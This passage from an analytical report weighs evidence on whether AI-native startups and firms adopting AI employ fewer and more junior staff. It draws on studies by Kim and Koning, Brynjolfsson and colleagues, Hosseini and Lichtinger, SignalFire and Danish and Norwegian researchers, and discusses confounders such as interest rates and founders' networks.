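AI-native startups raise about as much money as their peers but employ fewer people, so building around AI probably keeps some of them small. The evidence that it makes their teams more senior is weaker. Kim and Koning caution that their findings are correlational, and the gap in entry-level share is small enough that ordinary differences between founders could produce it. Their randomised experiment with Dahyeon Kim, *Mapping AI into Production*, did not measure seniority.

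### The experiment that would show cause

Founders choose whether to build around AI, so AI startups may differ from others in ways that would affect their staffing anyway. Let $Y_1$ be the entry-level share a startup would have if its founders built it around AI, and $Y_0$ the share it would have if they did not. The measured gap is then

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{AI}] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid \text{AI}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{non-AI}]\big)$$

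where $E$ means an average over the group named after the bar. The first term is the effect of AI on the startups that built around it. The bracket is selection bias, the difference that would have existed without AI. If AI startups would have been two points below their peers anyway, only two of the four points are an effect of AI. Staff records can't separate the two, because nobody observes the $Y_0$ of a startup that did build around AI.

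Researchers could remove the bias by recruiting founders before they hire anyone, randomly assigning half to build around AI and half to build similar businesses without it, and following both groups' staff for several years. But few founders would let researchers choose their product at random, and the second group would have to give up tools that their competitors use.

A more realistic experiment would coach a random half of the founders in building around AI and let them decide whether to do it. If the entry-level share varies between startups with a standard deviation of 25 points (the same guess as before), researchers would need about 610 startups in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference. But if the coaching changed the plans of only 30% of founders, the expected difference would be 1.2 points. Detecting that would take about 6,800 startups in each group,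 and Y Combinator's whole directory lists only about 5,000.

### Experienced founders

Founders often recruit their first employees from people they have worked with. Someone who leaves Google at 35 to start a company knows many senior engineers, while a student founder mostly knows other students. If experienced people are more likely to found AI startups, their teams will be more senior even if AI does none of the work.

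A small difference in hiring could produce the whole gap in entry-level share. The gap is four percentage points, or 0.6 of a person in a team of 15. It would appear if three in five AI startups gave one job to a founder's former colleague where an ordinary startup would have hired a beginner.

This would also explain why staff at AI startups more often come from prestigious employers and institutions, since founders from those places would be hiring their friends. Revelio's profiles include the founders' careers, so researchers could compare startups whose founders have similar experience. That would probably be the most useful check on the entry-level result.

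Founders' networks are a poor explanation for the smaller headcount. Experienced founders usually find it easier to raise money and recruit, so their companies should, if anything, be larger.

### Silicon Valley wages

AI startups are concentrated in Silicon Valley, where salaries are high. A company with a fixed payroll budget employs 25% fewer people if each costs a third more.

Wages are unlikely to explain a difference that large, because many of the comparison startups are in Silicon Valley too. If 60% of AI startups and 40% of the others were there, and salaries there were 30% higher than elsewhere, the average salary at AI startups would be about 5% higher. That would explain a team about 5% smaller. In services, AI-native firms have roughly 30% of their peers' headcount, so wages would have to be more than three times as high to explain the difference.

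The effect of high wages on the mix of staff is unclear, since juniors in Silicon Valley are expensive too. High rents slightly favour hiring experienced people, because a desk costs the same for a junior as for a senior. But experienced engineers there have offers from Google and Meta, which a startup may struggle to match.

### Products that need specialists

A startup that builds a model to read medical scans needs people who understand both machine learning and medicine, and few 22-year-olds do. The startup would employ few beginners even if AI had never done a beginner's work. AI would still be the reason its team is senior, but a junior programmer or support agent elsewhere could infer very little from that about their own prospects.

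The larger share of engineers and the advanced degrees fit this explanation. So does Kim and Koning's remark, quoted in HCAMag, that the high valuations per employee are consistent with AI "complementing technical expertise at the firm level".

But many AI startups now rent a foundation model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and using one takes ordinary programming skills. Only 15% of the AI-tagged startups in the Y Combinator sample sell AI infrastructure, the product most likely to need specialists. If specialists are the main reason for the senior teams, the entry-level share should be lowest at these infrastructure startups, not at those that sell full automation. Chip design and drug development companies that don't use AI would be another useful comparison, because they also need people with long training.

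This explanation also doesn't account well for headcount. A healthcare company may need a few people with doctorates, but that doesn't explain how it manages without most of the staff its peers have.

### Startups at an earlier stage

Two companies in the same Y Combinator batch can be at very different stages. One may already have customers, while the other may have just dropped its first idea. If AI startups tend to be at an earlier stage, they will be smaller and have more founders per employee, which lowers the entry-level share.

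Such a delay should matter less as companies get older. If headcount at ordinary startups grows by 60% a year at first, a startup that is six months behind is 21% smaller. Once growth slows to 20% a year, being six months behind makes it only 9% smaller, and it would have to be about 19 months behind to be 25% smaller. The headcount gap lasts at least three years after the accelerator, so a short delay is not enough to explain it.

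Similar funding also suggests a similar stage, since investors usually put more money into a company once it has customers. The inference is weaker for AI startups, because an investor excited about AI might give one with only a prototype the sum that an ordinary startup would get after a year of sales.

### Peers that hired when money was cheap

American interest rates were close to zero until March 2022, and investors looking for better returns put record sums into startups in 2021. Many of these startups hired more people than their sales could support. If the comparison firms still employed some of those people in January 2025, AI startups would look lean next to them even if building around AI had no effect on team size.

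Comparing startups within a cohort only partly solves this, because companies from the same batch can raise money at different times. An AI startup from the winter 2021 batch may have raised most of its money in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI fashionable and investors were telling founders to keep their teams small. A delivery startup from the same batch may have raised its money and hired its staff in 2021.

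The fact that the gap lasts three years does not help show whether building around AI causes it, because the evidence comes from the oldest batches, which had the best chance to hire while interest rates were low. A better test is whether the gap is as wide in the 2023 and 2024 batches, which all started after rates had risen. Neither Antoine Buteau nor HCAMag reports the gap for each batch.

By January 2025 the comparison firms had also had almost three years of higher interest rates in which to lay people off, so less of the 2021 hiring would remain in the records than if Kim and Koning had used data from 2022. The earlier low rates could plausibly have added several points to the 25% gap in headcount. Their effect on the share of juniors is harder to guess, because companies that hire many beginners in a boom may also lay them off first when it ends.

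### Before and after ChatGPT

The batches that Kim and Koning studied span the releases of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, so the researchers can compare AI startups from before and after. If AI startups already had smaller, more senior teams before good foundation models were on sale, those models can't be the reason.

The calculation would be

$$\delta = (\bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{non-AI}})_{\text{after}} - (\bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{non-AI}})_{\text{before}}$$

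where $\bar{Y}$ is the average entry-level share in each group. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. If AI startups were three points below their peers before ChatGPT and four points below afterwards, $\delta$ would be minus one point, and three-quarters of the present gap would be older than the technology that is supposed to explain it.

The abstract gives only pooled figures, and neither Antoine Buteau nor HCAMag mentions such a comparison. Kim and Koning would need to compare teams at the same company age, such as one year after joining Y Combinator. Sorting the January 2025 records by batch would not be enough, because by then even the 2020 startups had been able to use ChatGPT for two years. Startups from the winter 2020 to summer 2021 batches reached the one-year point before ChatGPT came out, and those from 2023 reached it afterwards. Kim and Koning should be able to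 reconstruct both groups' teams at that point from Revelio's job histories.

Even this comparison would be flawed, because ChatGPT changed who founds AI companies. Newer startups that no longer had to train their own models needed fewer specialists, which could raise their share of juniors and hide the effect of AI doing junior work. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* by following startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They found that startups whose tasks were more exposed to generative AI cut junior roles after ChatGPT appeared.

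### Are AI startups just short of money?

Meyer argues that comparable funding and valuations rule out the possibility that AI startups have fewer employees because they can't pay for more or because they are worse companies. He is mostly right about the money. A company that has raised as much as its peers can afford a similar team, so if it employs fewer people, it has either chosen a smaller team or is spending the money on something else.

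If AI startups raised their money later than others in the same cohort, they could have similar funding but smaller teams because they were still hiring. For example, a startup that raised $5 million in November 2024 would have the money by January 2025 but not the staff it planned to hire with it.

Burleigh and Antoine Buteau both report that AI startups raise about 20% more capital per employee. The startups' total funding would then be about 10% lower if they have 25% fewer employees, as in the Y Combinator sample, or about 6% higher if they have 12% fewer, as in the PitchBook data. Either total could reasonably count as "comparable".

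The 76% higher valuation per employee in PitchBook is more surprising. AI startups there have only 12% fewer employees, which on its own would raise valuation per employee by about 14%. To reach 76%, the companies themselves must have valuations about 55% higher:

$$0.88 \times 1.76 \approx 1.55$$

The result is approximate because not every startup discloses a valuation, so the two estimates may cover slightly different companies. But most of the 76% seems to come from investors paying more for AI companies, and only a small part from those companies having fewer staff. The abstract's description of valuations as "comparable" fits the Y Combinator sample much better.

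### Why a valuation is not a measure of output

Kim and Koning write in the SSRN abstract that comparable valuations imply more value created per employee. The version on INSEAD's website uses "suggesting" instead, which is closer to what the figures can support.

An investor in a young startup is mostly paying for a small chance of a very large success. In a simplified form, the valuation is

$$V = \frac{pX}{(1+r)^T}$$

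where $p$ is the chance that the startup succeeds, $X$ is what it would then be worth, $T$ is how many years that would take, and $r$ is the annual return the investor wants. With a 2% chance of a company worth $2 billion in seven years and a required return of 15%, the startup is worth about $15 million today. If the investor becomes more optimistic and puts the chance at 3%, the valuation rises to about $22.6 million. That is 50% more, nearly the whole difference in PitchBook, for a company with the same product, staff and sales.

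The investors' optimism could be correct. In 2023 and 2024 they had good reasons to think AI would improve, and it has improved faster than most people expected. But they were betting on the technology as well as on each company, and competition for AI deals could have pushed prices up further. Teo cites KPMG's finding that AI accounted for a substantial share of the largest US venture deals in the second quarter of 2026, so the demand has lasted well beyond the study period.

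Valuations also go out of date. Databases usually update them when a startup raises money, so a company that last did so in 2021 keeps its 2021 valuation until its next round. Dividing that valuation by the company's headcount in January 2025 mixes two dates. AI startups that raised money recently have valuations from the AI boom, while some of their peers have valuations from the 2021 boom, and it is hard to say which group this favors.

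*Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked instead at how quickly Y Combinator startups' valuations rise. Its preliminary result was that generative AI had not yet made them rise faster. One reason the post gives for doubting this result is the difficult economic climate, which could hide an improvement in the companies.

Revenue would be a better measure of what a company has achieved. Teo mentions another Forbes analysis from 2026, in which certain AI-native firms had significantly more revenue per employee than traditional public software companies. Comparing selected young firms with large established ones is a weak test, though, and revenue per employee has a problem of its own at companies that buy their AI from someone else:

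| | Conventional startup | AI-native startup |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3 million | $3 million |
| Hosting and AI model fees | $0.3 million | $1.2 million |
| Employees | 20 | 15 |
| Revenue per employee | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Revenue after those fees, per employee | $135,000 | $120,000 |

In this hypothetical example, the AI-native startup has a third more revenue per employee, but less after subtracting model fees. It pays a supplier for part of the work that employees would otherwise do. Model fees could also be one reason AI startups raise more capital per employee.

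### A randomised experiment with 515 startups

*Mapping AI into Production* reports a coaching experiment run in the AI Founder Sprint, an online accelerator that INSEAD launched in September 2025 for startups around the world. Nielsen writes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the median team had four people.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, registered their plan on the day the programme began, which left them less room to pick favourable outcomes later. They grouped the startups by continent, by progress (whether they had revenue, investment and a launched product) and by whether they already used AI in at least three ways. A computer then randomly assigned the startups within each group.

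According to Buteau's *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*, the random draw put 255 startups in the treatment group and 260 in the control group. Both groups received about $25,000 in credits for AI models and partner tools, and three hours of technical training a week. They differed only in a weekly 60-minute workshop, where founders in the control group learned standard startup methods, such as describing their ideal customer and testing ideas cheaply.

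Founders in the treatment group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, including Gamma, FazeShift and Ryz Labs, with diagrams of each process before and after. At Ryz Labs, a founder writes one description of a product and gives it to several AI coding tools, which build three versions at once. The founder then shows users the best version on a call and has AI rebuild it during the call.

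The results below come from the paper's abstract, Buteau and Nielsen:

| Outcome | Treatment group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| AI use cases | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
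| Demand for labour | unchanged |

The extra tasks were internal, such as writing code and building financial models. The two groups talked to customers and investors about equally often.

A lottery decided who attended which workshop, so experienced founders or a Silicon Valley address can't explain these differences. Only 1.6% of the startups dropped out, too few to explain much of the differences either. These results support the claim that reorganising around AI makes a startup more productive much better than the valuations do, because customers and revenue are things a company has actually obtained.

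The average revenue figure needs some care. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a typical startup did not nearly double its sales. If the control group had averaged $10,000 and the treatment group $19,000, and the whole gain had gone to the top tenth of the treated startups, those 25 or so companies would each have earned about $90,000 extra. One startup in the programme went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue in ten weeks with four paying customers, without hiring technical staff, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

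Buteau also reports that each additional AI use case raised revenue by 26%. This restates the main result, because the treatment group found 2.7 more use cases than the control group, and 26% growth compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by about 1.9. The 26% is right only if the workshops raised revenue entirely by increasing the number of use cases. They could also have given founders better ideas about what to sell or how to price it.

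### What the experiment leaves open about staffing

The treated founders may have sought less capital partly because they were following the example of companies they had studied. One of these, Ranger, first sold software testing as a manual service and then used AI to automate its own work, which let it delay raising outside money. Founders who had just learned about Ranger might seek less capital regardless of how AI had affected their own companies.

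The same could be true of AI-native startups generally. If founders and investors admire small teams like Gamma's, some companies will stay small because it is fashionable. Their headcount would then be a poor measure of how many people the work requires.

Kim and colleagues report "unchanged" demand for labour, which their registered plan defines as the number of distinct key skill sets a startup expects to seek in its job postings. A founder who wants one salesperson and a founder who wants five both list a single skill set. The measure therefore can't establish Nielsen's conclusion that AI caused no job losses in the experiment.

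It also can't show whether founders wanted more experienced people. A startup that had planned to hire a junior programmer and now wants a senior one would still list programming. None of the primary or secondary outcomes in the registered plan concerns seniority, and ten weeks is a short time for a team of four to change its mix of staff.

The control group is also a problem because its startups had the same AI tools and found 6.1 uses for them on average. The experiment therefore compares companies that use AI a lot with companies that use it somewhat less, whereas *AI-Native Firms* compares startups that label themselves as AI companies with startups that don't.

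Kim and Koning could still look up the 515 startups in Revelio's records in a year or two and count their entry-level workers. But with groups of 255 and 260, and the same guess about how much the entry-level share varies, they would have a good chance of detecting a gap only if it were about six percentage points or more, which is larger than the four-point gap in *AI-Native Firms*.

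## Is entry-level work shrinking at other employers too?

Employment of young workers has weakened at many established American employers since late 2022, mostly because companies are hiring fewer of them. By June 2026, the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in other occupations. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to this, and a large Danish study found no measurable effect of AI on earnings or hours.

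### Payroll records from ADP

The 19% comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. The paper follows one set of these clients from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. Unlike Revelio's data, payroll records don't depend on people keeping their online profiles up to date.

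Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could do or speed up, then divide the ranking into five equal groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while home health aides are near the bottom.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

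$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

The number of jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% is growth that young workers in exposed occupations missed out on.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample, so the study finds no widespread displacement.

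The headline figure has changed twice, partly because the method changed. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16% in the November version. Both estimates adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales, but the latest figure, 19%, does not. By the new measure, the gap has widened by four percentage points, from 15% in July 2025. Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes a news report that compares the 19% with the old 13%, which makes the change look like six points in a year.

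### Fewer hires rather than more departures

For young workers in exposed occupations, the gap opened up in hiring. The rate at which they leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. A 23-year-old programmer who already has a job is therefore in a much better position than one looking for a first job.

The way people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data from Anthropic, which sorts conversations with its Claude models by whether AI does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the first kind of use had about 10% lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The second kind had no clear link to young workers' employment, but went with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. This is the pattern to expect if software that answers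 customers replaces beginners but an assistant that advises beginners does not.

Experience appears to offer some protection. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. The first result is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many workers in the occupation have degrees, but the second holds up.

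Salaries have barely changed in response. Base pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs.

### Does the gap exist outside ADP's clients?

Large firms make up a bigger share of the ADP payroll sample than of the American economy. To see how much this matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed by about 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only about 2 in the survey. The survey estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

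The gap in professional, information and financial services was similar in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the ADP data show a gap of 7 points but young workers in exposed occupations did 25 points *better* in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain part of this difference. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the country as a whole, but young people who want office jobs in finance or technology have good reason to take it seriously.

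ADP's records are also of little use for studying startups, because few firms in the sample have under ten employees and none were founded after January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore studied almost entirely different employers from those Kim and Koning studied.

### What happened at companies that adopted AI

The payroll study compares occupations and has no data on which employers use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare companies instead, in their study of "GenAI integrator" jobs. For the latest version, from May 2026, they searched almost 199 million job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found at least one in about 603,000. They then used a language model to pick out the roughly 132,000 seeking someone to bring generative AI into the company's own work.

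A company that had posted even one such job counted as an adopter. That made 10,433 of the 281,111 firms adopters (the first version had 285,000 firms). The comparison group therefore includes companies whose staff use AI without a specialist to set it up, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters, and within six quarters was about 9% lower than if it had kept pace with other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Goldman (2025) reported in the Fortune article *As AI eats entry-level jobs, uncertainty fills the gap* that the first version of the study put the fall in junior employment at 7.7%.

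Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same company in the same quarter. This removes the effect of anything that affects a company's whole workforce, such as losing a big customer. The estimate was again about 9%.

Their figures are also a reason for caution about Kim and Koning's. From 2015 to 2025, juniors made up 41% of staff at the average adopter and 55% at the average non-adopter, so adopters' junior share was about a quarter lower. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so most of the difference must have other causes, such as the adopters' industries. Someone who compared the two groups at a single date might wrongly attribute it to AI. Kim and Koning's published gap also comes from a single date, though their comparison is better than this crude one because they match startups on industry and cohort.

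### How slower hiring reduced junior employment

After the start of 2023, adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than if they had followed the trend at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a drop of around 80% because the average firm in their sample had hired about five juniors per quarter. But adopters are much larger than the average firm and made about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer is closer to a 27% drop in their own junior hiring.

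Departures of juniors also fell, by about 1.1 per quarter, partly because people a company never hired can't leave it. The net loss was about 2.9 juniors per quarter, or 17 over six quarters. The average adopter has 546 employees, about 220 of them junior, so it lost about 8% of its juniors. This is close to the 9% that Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated directly, and it can be explained without an increase in dismissals.

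Faster promotion explains almost none of the decline. The share of juniors promoted each quarter rose by only 0.03 percentage points, from a base of 0.82%. If AI-native startups resemble these adopters, promotion explains little of why they have fewer entry-level workers.

The companies that adopted AI also changed what they asked juniors to do. In a sample of job postings, tasks that AI could do became rarer in their ads for junior jobs than in other firms' ads, but there was no such change for senior jobs. The evidence for the change in junior jobs is only moderately strong. Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether senior tasks had moved into junior jobs, as would happen if AI let beginners take on harder work, and found no sign of it.

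The declines were largest for juniors from mid-ranked universities and smaller for those from the most and least prestigious ones, so a preference for elite graduates can't fully explain them at these companies.

### The fall began very early

Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out. Few companies could have automated much junior work by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. This would be sensible, since not hiring someone is cheaper than hiring them and laying them off a year later.

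The explanation is plausible, but the study can't test it directly. If it is right, companies that expected too much of AI could resume some of the lost hiring. Something else may already have been reducing junior hiring in early 2023.

### The case for interest rates and overhiring

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for expansion, and companies that stop expanding usually cut hiring before they lay anyone off. Hiring freezes hurt people looking for a first job most, so junior employment could fall sharply even if AI had no effect.

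Technology companies also had too many staff. Goldman cites a colleague, Jeremy Kahn, who argues that companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft hired tens of thousands of people during the pandemic, sometimes before there was work for them, to keep them from rivals. They later laid off tens of thousands. Many of these jobs, such as programming, are among the most exposed to AI, so a correction in hiring could look like an effect of AI.

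A general slowdown in hiring can reduce young workers' employment more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, even if every employer cuts back equally. Suppose two occupations each employ 400 people aged 22 to 25, and 100 of them turn 26 each year. In the exposed occupation, which requires a degree, all 100 replacements are new hires. In the less exposed one, 50 are new hires and 50 are existing workers who have just turned 22. If hiring falls by 20%, the first occupation gets 80 replacements and its 22-to-25 age group shrinks by 5%, while the second gets 90 and its group shrinks by 2.5%.

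Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to this last argument by saying they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. In those groups, the way people enter jobs differs less between more exposed and less exposed occupations.

### The payroll authors' reply on interest rates

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted that interest rates affect overall employment, but argued that they don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The August update of the main study adds several tests, including one that adjusts for estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Without this adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell about 18 points behind that in the least exposed. The adjustment barely changes that figure.

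The test is weaker than it looks because its estimates of sensitivity to interest rates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect manufacturing and construction. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The estimates may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies that had relied on cheap venture capital.

The best argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap has continued to widen through mid-2026, long after rates peaked and began to fall. The gap is about the same size when computer occupations are excluded and only slightly smaller when technology firms are, so overhiring in technology can't account for most of it.

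Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether young workers in exposed occupations were only losing their pandemic gains. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, these workers' employment rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had erased the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 points took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

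Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested adopters' sensitivity to interest rates by looking at how firms responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy from 2015 to 2021. They found that adopters did not cut junior jobs more than other firms did. However, the surprises in those years were small compared with the rate increases that began in 2022.

### What the reply leaves unexplained

Education is a harder problem for the payroll study than interest rates. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from about 18 points to 9. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, employers would have had reason to hire fewer of them even without AI. But degrees teach the kind of written-down knowledge that AI is good at reproducing, so the adjustment may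 also remove part of AI's real effect. The data don't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

Remote work may also explain some of the decline, since beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, and employers may then want fewer of them. Adjusting the payroll data for remote work alone leaves a gap of about 15 points. Other researchers, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much more of the decline.

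The estimates that adjust for shocks to whole firms, the headline results in 2025, have become less reliable. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the August update in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They write that these estimates still point the same way but now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation, and that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

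AI is least likely to have caused the early part of the decline. With the researchers' fullest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. The dashboard, which updates the main results every month, attributes the earlier declines mostly to other causes. This gives reason to doubt that AI caused the sudden fall in early 2023 at the adopters Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, unless those companies were acting on expectations about AI.

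Employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and by less in the states that use it least. This suggests that AI may have reduced entry-level work, but the states that use Claude most could also have had larger technology booms before 2022, and the end of those booms could have produced the same pattern.

### New graduates in the technology industry

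The largest reported declines come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through its own database of more than 650 million people. Its *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that hiring of new graduates was about 65% lower than in 2019 at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and about 76% lower at early-stage startups. Those startups were backed by top 100 venture capital firms and had closed a seed to Series B round, roughly the first three stages of funding, in the previous four years.

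Overall hiring was 25% lower than in 2019 at the large companies and only 4% lower at the startups. If the large companies' hiring of new graduates fell by 65% while their total hiring fell by 25%, graduates' share of hires fell by about 53% (0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47). At the startups, their share fell by about 75%. The slowdown in total hiring therefore explains part of the drop in graduate hiring at the large companies and almost none of it at the startups.

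The year 2019 is a helpful base because it came before the pandemic boom. Hiring at the large companies peaked in 2022 at 63% above the 2019 level, so a comparison with 2022 would make the fall look much worse. But using 2019 doesn't fully remove the effects of overhiring. A company that hired too many beginners in 2021 now has plenty of people with five years' experience, and may need few new beginners for some time.

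The startup figure has also changed suspiciously fast. A year earlier, SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) put the drop in new-graduate hiring since 2019 at over 30% for startups and over 50% for big technology companies. To go from a little over 30% to 76%, startups would have had to cut this hiring by around 65% in about a year. That could have happened, but part of the change could also come from SignalFire counting a different set of startups.

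Some graduates who would once have taken these jobs now start companies. SignalFire reports that 2025 graduates of leading computer science programmes were twice as likely to call themselves founders as the class of 2022. A 22-year-old founder is not counted as a new-graduate hire, and if the company appears in Revelio's data, the title of chief executive may well place them several levels above entry level.

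SignalFire's counts establish that new graduates are having a hard time in technology. Its report attributes this to both AI and the end of low interest rates, but the counts can't separate the two causes. The report has no comparison group of companies that don't use AI, and every technology company it tracks went through the same rise in interest rates.

### Most executives report no effect

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

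This is strong evidence against large overall job losses, but it is compatible with a substantial decline among young workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the payroll sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, which is about 4.2% of all workers. A 19% shortfall in that group comes to 0.8% of total employment, or fewer than two people in a company of 200, spread over three and a half years. An executive could easily miss a change that small or attribute it to a slow year.

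Executives expected somewhat larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Employees in a separate survey expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. Executives make the hiring decisions, but neither group has much of a record of forecasting the effects of such a fast-changing technology.

### Denmark and its neighbours

The best evidence against an effect of AI so far comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) link surveys about chatbots to government records of earnings and hours worked. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI.

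Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours for individual workers or whole workplaces. Their estimates rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The result also holds for early-career jobs.

The results for workplaces are more relevant to hiring than those for workers. A study that follows people who already have jobs would miss those who were never hired, but hours would fall at a workplace that stopped recruiting. If juniors worked 15% of a workplace's hours and it employed 9% fewer of them, total hours would fall by about 1.4%, which is too small for the study to rule out. A fall of around 9% would be easier to detect in early-career jobs alone, so the separate result for those jobs is harder to reconcile with the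 American studies.

The Danish and American findings could both be right. Danish employers may have responded differently from American ones, and the Danish results stop about two years after ChatGPT came out. Since then, the American payroll gap has widened and AI has become far more capable. The Danish study does show that companies can adopt chatbots widely and reorganise tasks around them without quickly reducing the amount of work they pay for.

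More recent Norwegian data also show little change. Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used records of all private-sector employment up to February 2026 and found that employment had grown since October 2022 by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed. Sweden looks more like the US. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations there fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Overall, the Scandinavian evidence suggests a smaller effect than the American payroll data do, and possibly none.

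### Who counts as a junior?

The American figures describe different people and different kinds of change:

| Source | Who counts as junior | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most AI-exposed groups of occupations | 19% fewer | The number if they had kept pace with the same age group in other occupations since November 2022 |
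| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Revelio's two lowest seniority levels | 9% fewer | Firms that had not adopted AI, after six quarters |
| SignalFire | New graduates | 65% fewer hires at large technology companies, 76% fewer at startups | 2019 |
| Kim and Koning | Revelio's lowest seniority level | 15% smaller share of staff | Other startups in the same industry and cohort |

A 24-year-old with the title "junior software QA engineer" counts as junior in the first two studies but not in Kim and Koning's, because Revelio puts that title on its second level. If she graduated two years ago, SignalFire probably doesn't count her as a new graduate either. An older career changer can count as junior in both studies that use Revelio's levels, but can't appear in the payroll study's figure for young workers.

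These differences greatly affect the numbers. Entry-level workers make up roughly 27% of staff at Kim and Koning's comparison startups, but SignalFire's 2025 report found that new graduates were under 6% of startups' hires. Most people in entry-level jobs at startups must therefore have graduated some time ago or never graduated.

The number of hires also varies much more than the number of people employed. If a company has 100 juniors who each stay for four years, it hires 25 a year. If it cuts hiring by 65% for one year, it hires about nine and still has 84 juniors at the end. SignalFire would correctly report a 65% fall in hiring, while a payroll study would correctly report a 16% fall in the number of juniors employed.

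Hosseini and Lichtinger's result is the easiest to convert into Kim and Koning's measure. If juniors were 41% of an adopter's staff, and their number then fell by 9% while the number of seniors stayed the same, their share would drop to about 38.7%. That is a relative fall of 5.5%, around a third of the gap at AI-native startups. Established companies still employ people they hired before 2023, so their share of juniors would fall more slowly even if they now hired as AI-native startups do.

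## If each startup employs fewer juniors, are there fewer jobs overall?

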